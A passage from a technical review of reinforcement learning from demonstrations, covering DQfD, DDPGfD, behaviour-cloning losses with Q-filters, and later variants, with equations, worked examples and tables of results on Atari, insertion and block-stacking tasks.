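| Video Pinball | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 | 32,420 |

In most games, the demonstrations gave DQfD an early advantage that it did not keep. In the long run, the agent without demonstrations did better than DQfD on 22 of the 42 games. Hester and colleagues list 11 games on which DQfD beat the best score of the earlier methods they compared, but on four of these (Alien, Asteroids, Battle Zone and Gravitar), their own agent without demonstrations scored even higher.

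In a few games with sparse rewards, the agent barely scored without demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD scored eight times as much as imitation alone, but only 13% of the human's best score. In Private Eye, imitation alone scored slightly higher than DQfD, so there is no sign that reinforcement learning helped in that game. The only other games where imitation alone scored higher were Pitfall and Solaris.

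Atari is an imperfect test of learning from a sparse success reward because most of the games award points often. The agents also trained on a compressed version of each reward r, sign(r) × log(1 + |r|). Earlier versions of DQN had clipped every reward to 1, which made a 25,000-point reward in Private Eye worth no more than a 10-point one. With natural logarithms, those rewards become 10.1 and 2.4. But two 10-point rewards then total 4.8, more than the 4.6 for one 100-point reward, so the policy that maximizes the training reward may not maximize the score. DQfD later failed on the Hard-Eight tasks, a set of exploration problems with sparse rewards.

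### Which parts of DQfD mattered

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD without the margin loss on Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert. The agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly, which they had expected because the demonstrations leave many actions untried.

They compared DQfD with Replay Buffer Spiking, Human Experience Replay and Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories (ADET; Lakshminarayanan, Ozair and Bengio, 2016) on the same two games, giving every method the same demonstrations, prioritised replay and n-step returns. The version of ADET they tested was essentially DQfD with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, in place of the margin loss. It did much better than Replay Buffer Spiking and Human Experience Replay, which have no imitation loss, but not as well as DQfD.

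Having some imitation loss therefore seems to matter more than having this particular one. With three actions, the margin loss is zero once the estimated value of the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 above both others. Cross-entropy converts the estimates into probabilities, and a lead of 0.8 over both others gives the demonstrator's action a probability of only about 53%, so this loss would keep widening the gap. This may interfere more with the TD losses, although Hester and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

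They also didn't remove pre-training, permanent storage or the priority bonus one at a time, so their study can't show how much each contributed.

### Ape-X DQfD

A year later, Pohlen and colleagues, who included Hester and Vecerik, dropped pre-training. Their agent, Ape-X DQfD, collects experience with 128 copies playing in parallel. Throughout training, each batch of 256 transitions contains 64 from demonstrations and 192 from the agent's own play. The margin loss applies only to the human's highest-scoring attempt at each game, while the TD losses apply to every attempt.

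Ape-X DQfD also discounts future rewards much less than DQfD. With its γ of 0.999, a reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value, compared with 5% under DQfD's γ of 0.99. With so little discounting, neighbouring states have very similar values, and an update to one can easily disturb the next. An extra loss keeps training stable by penalising changes to the next state's estimate. The agent trains on the raw score and compresses the Q-values instead of the rewards, which preserves the best policy in a deterministic game.

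Ape-X DQfD scored 29,384 on Montezuma's Revenge and was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to complete the first level. On Private Eye, it scored 100,747, well above the human's best. On Pitfall, it scored 3,997, far above any earlier agent but below the average player's 6,464. It matched or beat the average player on 39 of the 42 games, compared with 25 for DQfD.

Pohlen and colleagues then tested the method on six games with parts of it removed. Without demonstrations, scores fell severely on the two sparse games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Removing only the margin loss made no significant difference. They think this is probably because they had applied the loss to just one attempt per game. Another possible reason is the higher γ, which lets replayed rewards guide the agent over hundreds of steps without imitation.

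TD updates on replayed demonstrations were enough in these sparse-reward games, so the margin loss isn't always necessary. It may have mattered more in DQfD because the discounted rewards were too small to guide the agent.

### Later versions and uses

Several later methods kept the margin loss but tried to reduce its influence. In *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) argue that the loss makes the agent act like the expert but generalise less well. Their agent learned to mine a diamond in Minecraft using DQfD's losses, but they gradually reduced the share of demonstrations in each batch. The agent had a separate policy for each subtask, and they pre-trained each policy with added recordings from the other subtasks. They switched off the margin loss for those recordings so that the policy could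 learn general skills, such as avoiding obstacles, without copying actions meant for a different goal.

*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the margin loss, with a margin of 1, to 200 episodes from a rule-based driving controller. The demonstration ratio falls from 0.6 to 0 over the first 1,000 episodes, and a Q-filter limits how much the agent copies poor actions.

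Another way to limit imitation is to ask for fewer demonstrations. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that queries the expert for an action only in states where its Q-values are unusually uncertain. On four tasks, this agent learned faster than methods that received the same number of demonstrated actions in advance.

Seo, Uruç and James (2024), in *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning*, applied the margin loss to continuous joint movements by splitting each joint's range into five intervals, picking the best one and splitting it again. Three rounds give 125 possible settings per joint, but the critic compares only five at a time. The margin loss applies in every round. The agent also treats its own successes as new demonstrations, so the loss can reinforce actions the agent discovered itself.

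Their experiments are closer to a true sparse success reward than Atari is. They covered 20 simulated manipulation tasks with a reward of 1 at the end. With 100 demonstrations per task and half of each batch drawn from demonstrations, the method consistently beat actor-critic agents and overtook pure imitation on most tasks. However, all the reinforcement-learning agents had an imitation loss, so the comparison doesn't measure how much that loss contributed.

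Cross-entropy is also still used. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) includes a comparison agent that adds it to Q-learning during both pre-training and interaction, which is closer to ADET than to DQfD.

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, left out the imitation loss. A language model wrote a rule-based policy for small grid worlds with keys and doors, where the agent is rewarded only for finishing the task. They pre-trained a Q-network on the policy's successful episodes, using one-step and n-step losses. On three of the tasks, an ordinary DQN scored close to zero for most of training, while the pre-trained agent learned much earlier. This is only weak evidence that pre-training can help without an imitation loss, because the agent also followed the written policy for part of its exploration.

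Even without a margin loss, the pre-trained network tended to repeat the written policy's mistakes and had to unlearn them. Kadkol and Wong therefore tried a different way to set the initial values when demonstrations are poor. They trained an imitator, measured its return from each state, and gave every action in that state the same initial value. Unlike DQfD, which starts the agent with a strong preference for the demonstrator's action, this method gives it only an estimate of which states are promising. When they replaced one or two of the written policy's eight sub-skills with random actions, the agent still learned faster than one without help.

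## DDPG from Demonstrations (DDPGfD): replay in place of a shaped reward

DQfD works only with discrete actions. Vecerik and colleagues built DDPGfD on DDPG to handle continuous actions, such as the joint velocities of a robot arm. DDPGfD has no imitation loss, so the demonstrations affect training only through replay. The insertion experiments therefore test fairly directly whether replay can take the place of a hand-designed reward.

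### How DDPGfD changes DDPG

DDPGfD loads the demonstrations into the replay buffer before the agent's first action and never deletes them or any of the agent's own transitions. The published algorithm lists the number of pre-training updates as an input, but no step uses it. Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018) confirm in *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position* that DDPGfD had no pre-training. They found that, in simulation, any amount of pre-training harmed an agent that lacked an imitation loss and the other losses they had added.

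Like DQfD, DDPGfD draws transitions from the buffer by priority, but the formula is different:

$$p_i = \delta_i^2 + \lambda_3 \left|\nabla_a Q(s_i,a_i)\right|^2 + \epsilon + \epsilon_D$$

As in DQfD, δ is the last TD error and ε is a small constant. The second term, weighted by λ₃, measures how steeply the critic's estimate changes with the action. Where the slope is steep, a small change in action changes the estimate a lot, so the actor has more to learn. The last term, ε_D, is a bonus for demonstrations only.

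DDPGfD uses a priority exponent of 0.3, lower than DQfD's 0.4, but it favors large errors more strongly because it squares the TD error. If the other terms in the priority are negligible, the agent draws a transition with ten times the TD error about 4 times as often, compared with 2.5 times under DQfD.

DDPGfD also corrects fully for uneven sampling from the start (β = 1), so the average influence of the demonstrations depends on their share of the buffer, which shrinks as the agent adds its own transitions. At six steps a second, the robot takes seven minutes to add as many transitions as the 100 demonstrations contain. After an hour, the demonstrations make up about 10% of the buffer.

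The critic trains on both one-step and n-step targets. After each step, the agent stores the ordinary transition and a second entry that jumps n steps, with the discounted rewards already added up. The critic's loss is

$$L_{\text{critic}} = L_1 + \lambda_1 L_n + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reg}}$$

The last term is an L2 penalty, and the actor loss has one too. The n-step loss relies on the recorded actions coming from a policy close to the current one. Human demonstrations don't early in training, so the n-step returns computed from them are biased.

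Apart from the L2 penalty, the actor follows the critic:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi(s)} \, \nabla_\theta \pi(s) \right]$$

The formula contains the actor's own choice, π(s), but not the demonstrator's action. If the demonstrator lowered the plug slowly and the critic assigns a higher value to a faster push, DDPGfD has no equivalent of DQfD's margin loss to pull the actor back to the slow movement. The drawback is that it also has no loss to keep the critic's estimates for untried actions low.

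### Forty updates for every step

DDPG originally made one update per environment step. DDPGfD makes 40 updates per step and runs them all after each attempt ends, so a 25-step attempt leads to 1,000 updates. The number of updates per step is called the update-to-data ratio.

The idea of making several learning updates per environment step came from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017). In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, they trained a simulated arm to grasp a Lego brick and to stack one it already held. They used no demonstrations, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With one update per step, the agents had made no visible progress on stacking after a million steps, and only a few could grasp. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 steps for stacking and 300,000 for grasping.

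Popov and colleagues suggest that one update per step leaves the networks poorly fitted to the data already collected. A poorly fitted policy also collects less useful experience for later training.

With one update per step, the agent replays each transition on average as many times as there are transitions in a batch. The 2018 follow-up kept the 40 updates per step and used batches of 256, so the agent replayed each transition about 10,000 times on average. This reuse reduces the robot time needed, though the extra updates take computing time. Twenty minutes of robot movement took 1.5 to 2.5 hours in total, mainly because of resets and learning.

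Reusing data heavily can also make learning unstable. If the buffer no longer reflects the states the current policy visits, the critic's estimates for those states can be wrong, and training may diverge. Vecerik and colleagues found that they could make up to 20 updates per step without making each update less effective, and they chose 40 as a compromise between saving data and keeping training stable.

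*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) notes that a higher ratio of updates to environment steps can save data, but simply raising it can make performance worse. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard off-policy methods usually stay at one update per step to avoid overfitting, while recent methods use around 20 and add safeguards such as normalisation or groups of critics. DDPGfD had neither safeguard, only target networks and the L2 penalty.

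### The sparse and the hand-shaped reward

Each simulated task had two reward functions. The sparse one is

$$r = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } \sum_i W_g \lVert g_i - x_i \rVert < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where xᵢ is a point on the tip of the plug, gᵢ is the place where that point should end up, W_g weights the errors in different directions, and ε is a tolerance.

The shaped reward uses three weighted distances: from the tip to the goal (d_g), from the tip to the socket opening (d_o), and from the opening to the goal (D). It combines them in two parts:

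$$c_g = \min(d_g, D), \qquad c_o = \begin{cases} d_o & \text{if } d_g > D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$r = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, -k \log\left(m(c_o + c_g)\right)\right)\right) - 1$$

The constants k and m set the scale, and the reward rises from −1 far away to 0 near the goal. The c_o term guides the plug towards the opening until it is inside, after which only the distance to the goal counts. The published condition for c_o compares c_g with D, which c_g can never exceed, so the version here corrects what appears to be an error.

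A made-up example shows why DDPG got stuck with a plain distance reward and why the weights in the shaped reward needed such careful tuning. Suppose the socket is 3 cm deep and the plug is resting against its outer wall, level with the goal and 1 cm to the side. To get in, the plug has to rise to the height of the opening, move across and go down. The table gives the distance that each reward penalises at each point on this route.

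| Position of the tip | Plain distance | Two-phase, equal weights | Two-phase, sideways errors × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the wall, level with the goal | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Beside the opening, at its height | 3.2 | 4 | 7 |
| At the opening | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fully inserted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is based on plain distance, it gets worse throughout the climb before it can improve, so the agent stays where it is. Splitting the reward into two phases doesn't fix this by itself. With equal weights, the place where the agent stops is less than 3 cm from the goal, so the plug is scored as already inside. The reward improves along every part of the route only when sideways errors are weighted much more heavily.

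The same problem appears in recent work. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to insert a hexagonal peg, using a reward based on the distance between matching points on the peg and its target. Success stayed near zero, and the agent learned to put the peg down beside the hole at roughly the right height. With a different hand-designed reward, which credits downward movement only to the extent that the peg is aligned, the agent reached 98.2% success without demonstrations.

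### Demonstrations and shaping, with and without each other

In the central experiment, Vecerik and colleagues tested agents with and without demonstrations, under both sparse and shaped rewards, on the four simulated insertion tasks, with 64 trials of each combination. The agent without demonstrations also had prioritised replay, n-step returns, L2 penalties and the other improvements, so the comparison isolates the effect of the demonstrations much better than DQfD's Atari experiments did.

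| | Sparse reward | Hand-shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations (DDPG) | Worse than DDPGfD on every task | Solved the tasks, but less well and less reliably than DDPGfD |
| Demonstrations (DDPGfD) | Nearly as good as with the shaped reward | Solved the tasks |

The main result, in the bottom row, is that a carefully tuned reward added little once the agent had demonstrations. DDPGfD with the sparse reward did better than DDPG with the shaped reward, even on the computer-drive task, where the demonstrations were relatively poor. Its results also varied much less from trial to trial.

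This result is more convincing because all the learning curves show the shaped reward, whichever reward the agent trained on. The sparse-reward agents came close to the shaped-reward agents on this measure, even though they weren't trained to maximise it. But the curves don't give success rates, so they don't show how often each agent would get the plug in.

DDPGfD usually finished in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator, or roughly 6 to 12 instead of 25. A network that only imitated the demonstrations did poorly on every task. Discounting makes the return higher when the agent finishes sooner, and DDPGfD has no margin loss to keep the agent at the demonstrator's pace.

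DDPG may have done poorly with the sparse reward because the agent never reached the goal, or because it reached the goal and failed to learn from it. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) showed that this kind of algorithm can get stuck on a poor policy in deterministic tasks with sparse rewards, even in a very simple control problem. Demonstrations might help in either case, and the four-way comparison can't distinguish between the two.

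### From 100 demonstrations to one

The team also trained DDPGfD on the sparse-reward version of clip insertion with 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 100 demonstrations. One demonstration was enough to solve the task. More demonstrations helped, but the team reports diminishing returns at 50 to 100. They list no test with 50.

The result with one demonstration matters more for understanding the method than for saving work, because even 100 demonstrations were quick to record. After an hour of practice, the transitions from a single demonstration would make up only about 0.1% of the buffer, so by then the agent must be learning mostly from its own successes.

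The physical test used a nylon clip fixed to the gripper of a robot arm. A separate controller reduced the force when the clip pressed against the housing, so the agent could explore safely. DDPGfD with the sparse reward learned faster than DDPG with the shaped reward. However, there were only two runs, so the test shows that the method can work on a real robot but gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

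### Did demonstrations replace reward engineering?

Vecerik and colleagues claim that demonstrations "replace the need for carefully engineered rewards". For these four tasks, there is good evidence that demonstrations replaced one kind of reward engineering. The sparse reward needs no opening points, separate phases or balance between them.

The sparse reward still needs measurements. Both the sparse and shaped rewards use the positions of the plug tip and the goal and a set of weights for the errors, and the sparse reward also uses a tolerance. The simulator provides exact positions. On the physical robot, the researchers supplied the socket's position and calculated the position of the clip's prongs from the arm's joint angles. In the 2018 follow-up, Vecerik and colleagues point out that joint sensors can't detect a flexible plug bending, so this way of judging success is unsuitable for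 parts like the clip in the physical test. They trained a camera-based success detector instead.

The tasks also suited the method, because they took about 25 steps, the plug was already in the gripper, and the socket stayed in one place. In the follow-up, the socket opening moved by 2 to 4 cm between attempts, and the agent was no longer given the opening's position. The agent could not solve this version without a camera. Replay alone fails on some longer tasks, which is one reason later methods add an imitation loss.

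Even for insertion, a sparse reward and a few demonstrations aren't always enough. In *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Luo, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) developed DDPGfD into an industrial system that succeeded in 99.8% of about 13,000 trials. But when the plug slipped down outside the socket, the agent couldn't learn on its own to lift it out, because the sparse reward is zero everywhere around that position. A person took over and guided it back, and about ten such corrections were enough. The engineers didn't have to design a shaped reward, but a human operator had to do some of the work instead.

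*SHaRe-RL* (2025) also relies on corrections during training. On an industrial assembly task with a sparse reward, its success rate after three hours was 45% without corrections and 35% without corrections or demonstrations. An agent with a dense reward and no human help mostly hovered above the opening. This comparison can't show whether the sparse reward was better, because the dense-reward agent also lacked the sparse-reward agent's built-in movement routines.

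Luo and colleagues also dropped prioritised replay, a central part of DDPGfD, and sampled every transition with equal probability. They found that prioritisation consistently hurt performance, perhaps because the human actions and old attempts in the buffer differ so much from the current policy. The 2018 follow-up had already gone back to uniform sampling and one-step transitions. The original experiments didn't remove prioritisation and n-step returns one at a time, so there is little reason to think that replay needs prioritisation to replace shaping.

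Some researchers still use both demonstrations and shaping. In *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables and connectors, one agent draws half of its replayed data from demonstrations. Its reward for inserting a connector has separate terms for reaching, grasping, carrying, alignment and depth, and a bonus for success. Unlike DDPGfD's tasks, this one includes picking up the connector. The benchmark doesn't show that the agent needs all these terms.

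The original experiment is also limited because its shaped reward replaced the success reward instead of being added to it, and was not potential-based. The comparison shows that demonstrations made one tuned distance reward almost unnecessary, but it doesn't test adding a potential-based term to the sparse reward, or using a shaping reward that a network learns from recordings.

More recent evidence suggests that a shaped reward can still help agents that replay demonstrations. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent the same 20 demonstrations to replay on three real insertion tasks. After 30 minutes of training, agents with a learned potential-based shaping reward succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 23.3% for agents with only the sparse reward. This is evidence of faster learning, from only three runs per task, and the sparse-reward agents might have caught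 up with more training.

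## Behaviour-cloning losses and when to stop imitating

In DDPGfD, the demonstrator's actions affect the actor only through the critic's estimates, which isn't enough on some longer tasks. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) adds a behaviour-cloning (BC) loss that trains the actor directly on those actions, and a rule for switching the loss off wherever the agent has found a better action. Several later methods try to improve on that rule.

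### An imitation loss for the actor

The method starts from DDPG and keeps 100 demonstrations in a separate buffer. Each batch contains 1,024 of the agent's own transitions and an extra 128 from the demonstrations, so the demonstration ratio stays at 11% however much experience the agent collects. Both networks train on the whole batch, and the actor has an additional loss on the 128 demonstration transitions:

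$$L_{BC} = \sum_{i=1}^{128} \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Here aᵢ is the demonstrator's action and π(sᵢ) is the actor's. If the demonstrator's action was 0.6 and the actor's is 0.1, the loss is 0.5², or 0.25. Each update moves the actor's weights in the direction

$$\lambda_1 \nabla J - \lambda_2 \nabla L_{BC}$$

where ∇J is DDPG's usual gradient towards actions that the critic rates highly. Nair and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.001 and λ₂ to 1/128. The second weight turns the sum into an average, so the average imitation error has a weight of 1 and the average Q-value a weight of 0.001.

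These weights hold the actor close to the demonstrator. Suppose actions run from −1 to 1, and the critic's estimate rises by 20 for each unit the actor moves from the demonstrated action, which is steep given that Q-values in their simpler tasks lie between −50 and 0. If both averages covered the same states, the two gradients would balance at a distance d where 0.001 × 20 = 2d, so the actor would settle 0.01 from the demonstrated action. A constant BC loss therefore keeps the agent from improving much on the demonstrator.

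### The Q-filter on two transitions

The Q-filter applies the BC loss only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the actor's:

$$L_{BC} = \sum_{i=1}^{128} \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \; \mathbb{1}\left[\, Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \,\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here are two made-up transitions from a plug insertion, with the action reduced to a single number, the speed of the movement:

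| | Carrying the plug | Lowering the plug |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's action | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Actor's action | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Critic's estimate for the demonstrator's action | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Critic's estimate for the actor's action | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| BC loss without the filter | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| BC loss with the filter | 0.25 | 0 |

The filter keeps the carrying transition, and the loss raises the actor's speed from 0.1 towards 0.6. It drops the lowering transition because the critic assigns a higher value to the actor's faster movement. That transition still trains the critic, and it can pass the filter later if the critic's estimates change. But if lowering the plug at 0.8 would jam it and the critic hasn't learned this yet, the filter has dropped a transition the actor should have imitated.

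### Relabelled goals and resets

Nair and colleagues combined the BC loss with Hindsight Experience Replay. They gave the actor and critic the goal as an input and stored a second copy of each episode with its final state as the goal. This relabelling also makes failed demonstrations useful. In a task where the robot had to slide a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, but the others still provided rewards once relabelled.

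However, relabelling can't help the robot learn a behaviour it never produces. When the target is in the air, the robot has to grasp the block, and random actions almost never do this. Hindsight Experience Replay alone failed completely on this pick-and-place task, while the full method solved it. Hindsight Experience Replay alone could learn pushing and sliding, but the full method learned pushing four times as fast and sliding twice as fast.

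For longer tasks, the researchers also tried starting some training episodes from a random point in a demonstration, using the demonstration's final state as the goal. Hosu and Rebedea had similarly restarted their Atari agent from states in human play. Such restarts require an environment that can be set to any state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot.

### Stacking up to six blocks

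In the main test, a simulated arm had to build a tower from blocks scattered on a table. The first block was already in position, so a tower of six needed five pick-and-place movements, and the agent had 250 steps to make them. A person recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality, and the team discarded more than half of the recordings because the tower fell when the person let go of a block.

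The fully sparse reward was 1 when every block was within 5 cm of its place and 0 otherwise. The team used a denser "step" reward, equal to the number of blocks in place minus one, for some four-block towers and all five- and six-block towers. The table gives each method's best success rate during training, taking the median over its runs.

| Blocks and reward | Runs | BC loss and Q-filter | With resets as well | BC only | Hindsight Experience Replay only | BC, then Hindsight Experience Replay |
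|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, fully sparse | Not stated | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3, fully sparse | 5 | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4, fully sparse | 2 | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4, step | 2 | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 2 | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6, step | 1 | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

The strongest result is for stacking three blocks, where neither imitation nor reinforcement learning alone could do the task, but the combination almost always succeeded at its best. The results for taller towers are much less certain, and the only evidence that the method can stack six blocks is a single run that reached 32% success.

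Restarting episodes from demonstrations raised the success rate from 1% to 54% on four blocks with the fully sparse reward, but lowered it on three. Nair and colleagues suggest that these resets give the agent too much practice on the later parts of the task and inflate its Q-values.

### What happened without each part

Without the BC loss, the agent could still replay the demonstrations, much as in DDPGfD. It took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks, and on the longer tasks it never succeeded. With four blocks and the step reward, it placed one more block and then stopped.

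An agent that often knocks blocks off can do better by leaving the stack unfinished. With two blocks in place and γ = 0.98, doing nothing more earns a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 50. Adding a third block would raise this total to 100, and knocking the second one off would lower it to 0. If every failed attempt knocks the second block off, trying to add the third is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. The BC loss overcomes this by pulling the actor towards the demonstrator's next movement even when the expected reward from trying is low.

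The fully sparse reward doesn't create this trap, because an unfinished tower earns nothing. That may be why the agent without a BC loss eventually learned the three-block task, although stacking three blocks is also easier than stacking four.

Removing the Q-filter slowed learning on three blocks but had mixed effects on the taller towers. The researchers think the step reward made the agent less dependent on the demonstrations, so their flaws mattered less. Alternatively, if the critic assigned higher values to stopping, the filter may sometimes have removed actions the agent needed to copy. Without Hindsight Experience Replay, the agent had a 0% success rate on three blocks, so the demonstrations and the BC loss were not enough for that task.

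### Why a cloned actor lost its skill

The last column of the stacking table covers runs in which the team cloned the demonstrator before switching to reinforcement learning. The policy lost the skill within the first epoch of training. The column's success rates match those of behaviour cloning alone, probably because each run performed best before reinforcement learning began.

The cloned actor started out with reasonable actions, but its critic was untrained. DDPG moves the actor in whichever direction the critic's estimate rises, and in an untrained network that direction is arbitrary. Suppose the cloned actor correctly carries the plug at a speed of 0.6, but the critic's estimates happen to be higher at lower speeds. Each update then slows the actor down, and without a BC loss nothing moves its speed back toward 0.6.

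Training the critic first on replayed data didn't solve the problem either. The critic needed data from the actor's own behaviour, because demonstrations show little about what happens when the actor strays from them.

*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) addresses the same problem by extracting Q-values from the cloned policy. It uses this approach, called Q2RL, to train real robots with a sparse reward.

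### Problems with filters and schedules

A constant BC loss holds the agent back once it could do better than the demonstrator. The Q-filter can remove this limit, but it depends on the critic, which is least accurate early in training, when the agent most needs the demonstrations. The critic's errors also tend to favour the actor, because training steers the actor towards actions that the critic overrates. The filter may therefore reject good demonstrations more than half the time.

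Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, ran into this when they trained a simulated arm to push blocks. The ordinary Q-filter dropped most of the demonstration data and slowed learning. They added a tolerance, ε, so that the BC loss applies whenever

$$Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i)) - \epsilon\, \lvert Q(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \rvert$$

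For the lowering transition above, the tolerance of 0.02 they used in simulation reduces the threshold from 0.95 to 0.931, so the filter still drops the demonstrator's 0.90. With the tolerance of 0.1 they used on a real robot, the threshold is 0.855, so the filter keeps the 0.90. They suggest starting with a large tolerance and gradually reducing it.

The evidence comes from five runs per method with 120 demonstrations, on a task that also gave a small reward for moving the block forward. This rule could work less well with a purely sparse reward, because the tolerance is a percentage of the Q-value and would be close to zero if the critic's early estimates were close to zero.

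The filter's yes-or-no decision may also make training unstable. If the critic rates the demonstrator's action at 0.90, the BC loss applies in full when the actor's action is rated 0.89 and vanishes when that rating rises to 0.91. *SCAPE* (Kim, Niekum and Deshpande, 2021) states that this makes the gradients oscillate and prevents convergence. It credits the observation to Nair and colleagues, but their paper doesn't report it.

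Their own experiment offers some indirect support. SCAPE trains robots to handle fragile objects, using 25 demonstrations and a Q-filter. Once the success rate reaches a set level (65% in two of the three tasks), the agent stops imitating the demonstrations and imitates its own past actions instead. Without this switch, learning was slower and varied more between runs. The Q-filter also helped, because agents without it kept breaking the object during training. But the experiment didn't compare this yes-or-no filter with a gradual one, and the reward included a dense penalty for using force.

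A simpler option is to reduce the weight of the BC loss on a fixed schedule. Kim and colleagues object that it's unclear how fast the weight should fall, and that the agent can still pick up the demonstrator's bad habits before the weight falls.

Papers also disagree about how much harm an early critic does. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) weights the BC loss by how much better than average the critic rates the teacher's action. It notes that the critic may be uninformative before the first success, so the method initially works much like ordinary BC. By contrast, *Reverse to Advance* (2026) found a critic useful early on for filtering training data made by reversing recordings of easier tasks. Without the filter in the first two rounds of training, second-round success was 50% instead of 77.5% on rod insertion, and 82.5% instead of 100% on stacking. These runs reached 87.5%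 and 100% one round later, so the setback was temporary. This use of a critic differs from the Q-filter, and the comparison used only one random seed.

### Keeping the imitator separate

Another way to avoid losing the cloned skill is to leave the cloned network alone. Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, train an imitation policy on the demonstrations, freeze it, and then train a second actor by reinforcement learning. At each step, both policies propose an action and the robot takes the one that the critic rates higher. The critic's training target uses the better proposal too:

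$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \{a^{IL},\, a^{RL}\}} Q(s', a')$$

Here a^IL is the action the imitator proposes in the next state, and a^RL is the action the new actor proposes. Suppose the robot has carried the plug to the align position, where the critic assigns a value of 0.3 to the new actor's action and 0.81 to the imitator's. With γ = 0.9, the target for the carrying action is 0.729 instead of 0.27. The success reward can therefore spread back through the task before the new actor has learned to complete it.

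The method has no BC loss on the new actor, so there is no weight to tune or reduce. It still relies on the critic, and a bad estimate leads to a bad choice of action but doesn't damage the imitator. If the critic underrates the best action from the start and the method always picks the imitator's, the robot may never try the better action and correct the estimate. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues also tested a version that sometimes picks the lower-rated proposal, which worked better when the agent received exact positions instead of camera images.

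One study compared its own method, which uses a separate imitator, with RLPD, which has no BC loss, and with an agent that first cloned the demonstrations and then trained with a BC loss whose weight fell over time. Every task gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On four fairly easy simulated tasks with three demonstrations each, the agent with the falling BC weight did about as well as the method with the separate imitator, though its starting weight had to be tuned. On a harder task, fitting a square nut over a peg using camera images, only the method with the separate imitator solved the task within 500,000 steps, while the other two stayed below 60% success.

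The hardest real-world task was hanging a cloth on a hook, with 30 demonstrations and 30,000 steps of practice. In 20 test attempts each, the separate imitator method succeeded 85% of the time and imitation alone 65%. The two competing methods succeeded 15% and 35% of the time, both worse than imitation alone. In the harder simulated tasks, some of the separate imitator method's advantage came from dropout in the actor, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Adding dropout to the competing methods helped them considerably, but they still learned more slowly.

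### Imitating in proportion to confidence

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, replaced the yes-or-no filter with a weight between 0 and 1. Their method, SPReD, trains ten critics and treats the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. One version, SPReD-P, sets the weight to the probability that the demonstrator's action is better:

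$$p = \Phi\left( \frac{\bar{Q}(s,a_d) - \bar{Q}(s,\pi(s))}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma^2}} \right)$$

Q̄ is the critics' average estimate, the two σ terms are the standard deviations of their estimates for each action, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. For the two plug transitions, the weights would be:

| Standard deviation of each estimate | Carrying (0.73 against 0.40) | Lowering (0.90 against 0.95) |
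|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

When the critics' estimates differ widely, SPReD-P imitates every demonstrated action at roughly half strength. As the estimates move closer together, it behaves more like the Q-filter.

The other version, SPReD-E, uses the weight exp(A/β) − 1, limited to between 0 and 1, where A is the demonstrator's average advantage and β grows with the spread of the critics' estimates. An advantage of 0.33 gets a weight of 1 if β is 0.4 but 0.39 if β is 1. Unlike SPReD-P, this version imitates very little when the critics are very uncertain.

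The researchers tested both with Hindsight Experience Replay on eight simulated tasks with sparse rewards. The table gives success rates for four of the tasks, averaged over five runs, after one million steps (ten million for stacking).

| Task | Q-filter | Q-filter with ten critics | RLPD | SPReD-P | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 79% | 88% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Pick-and-place | 61% | 69% | 64% | 83% | 89% |
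| Stacking two blocks | 5% | 14% | 6% | 84% | 92% |
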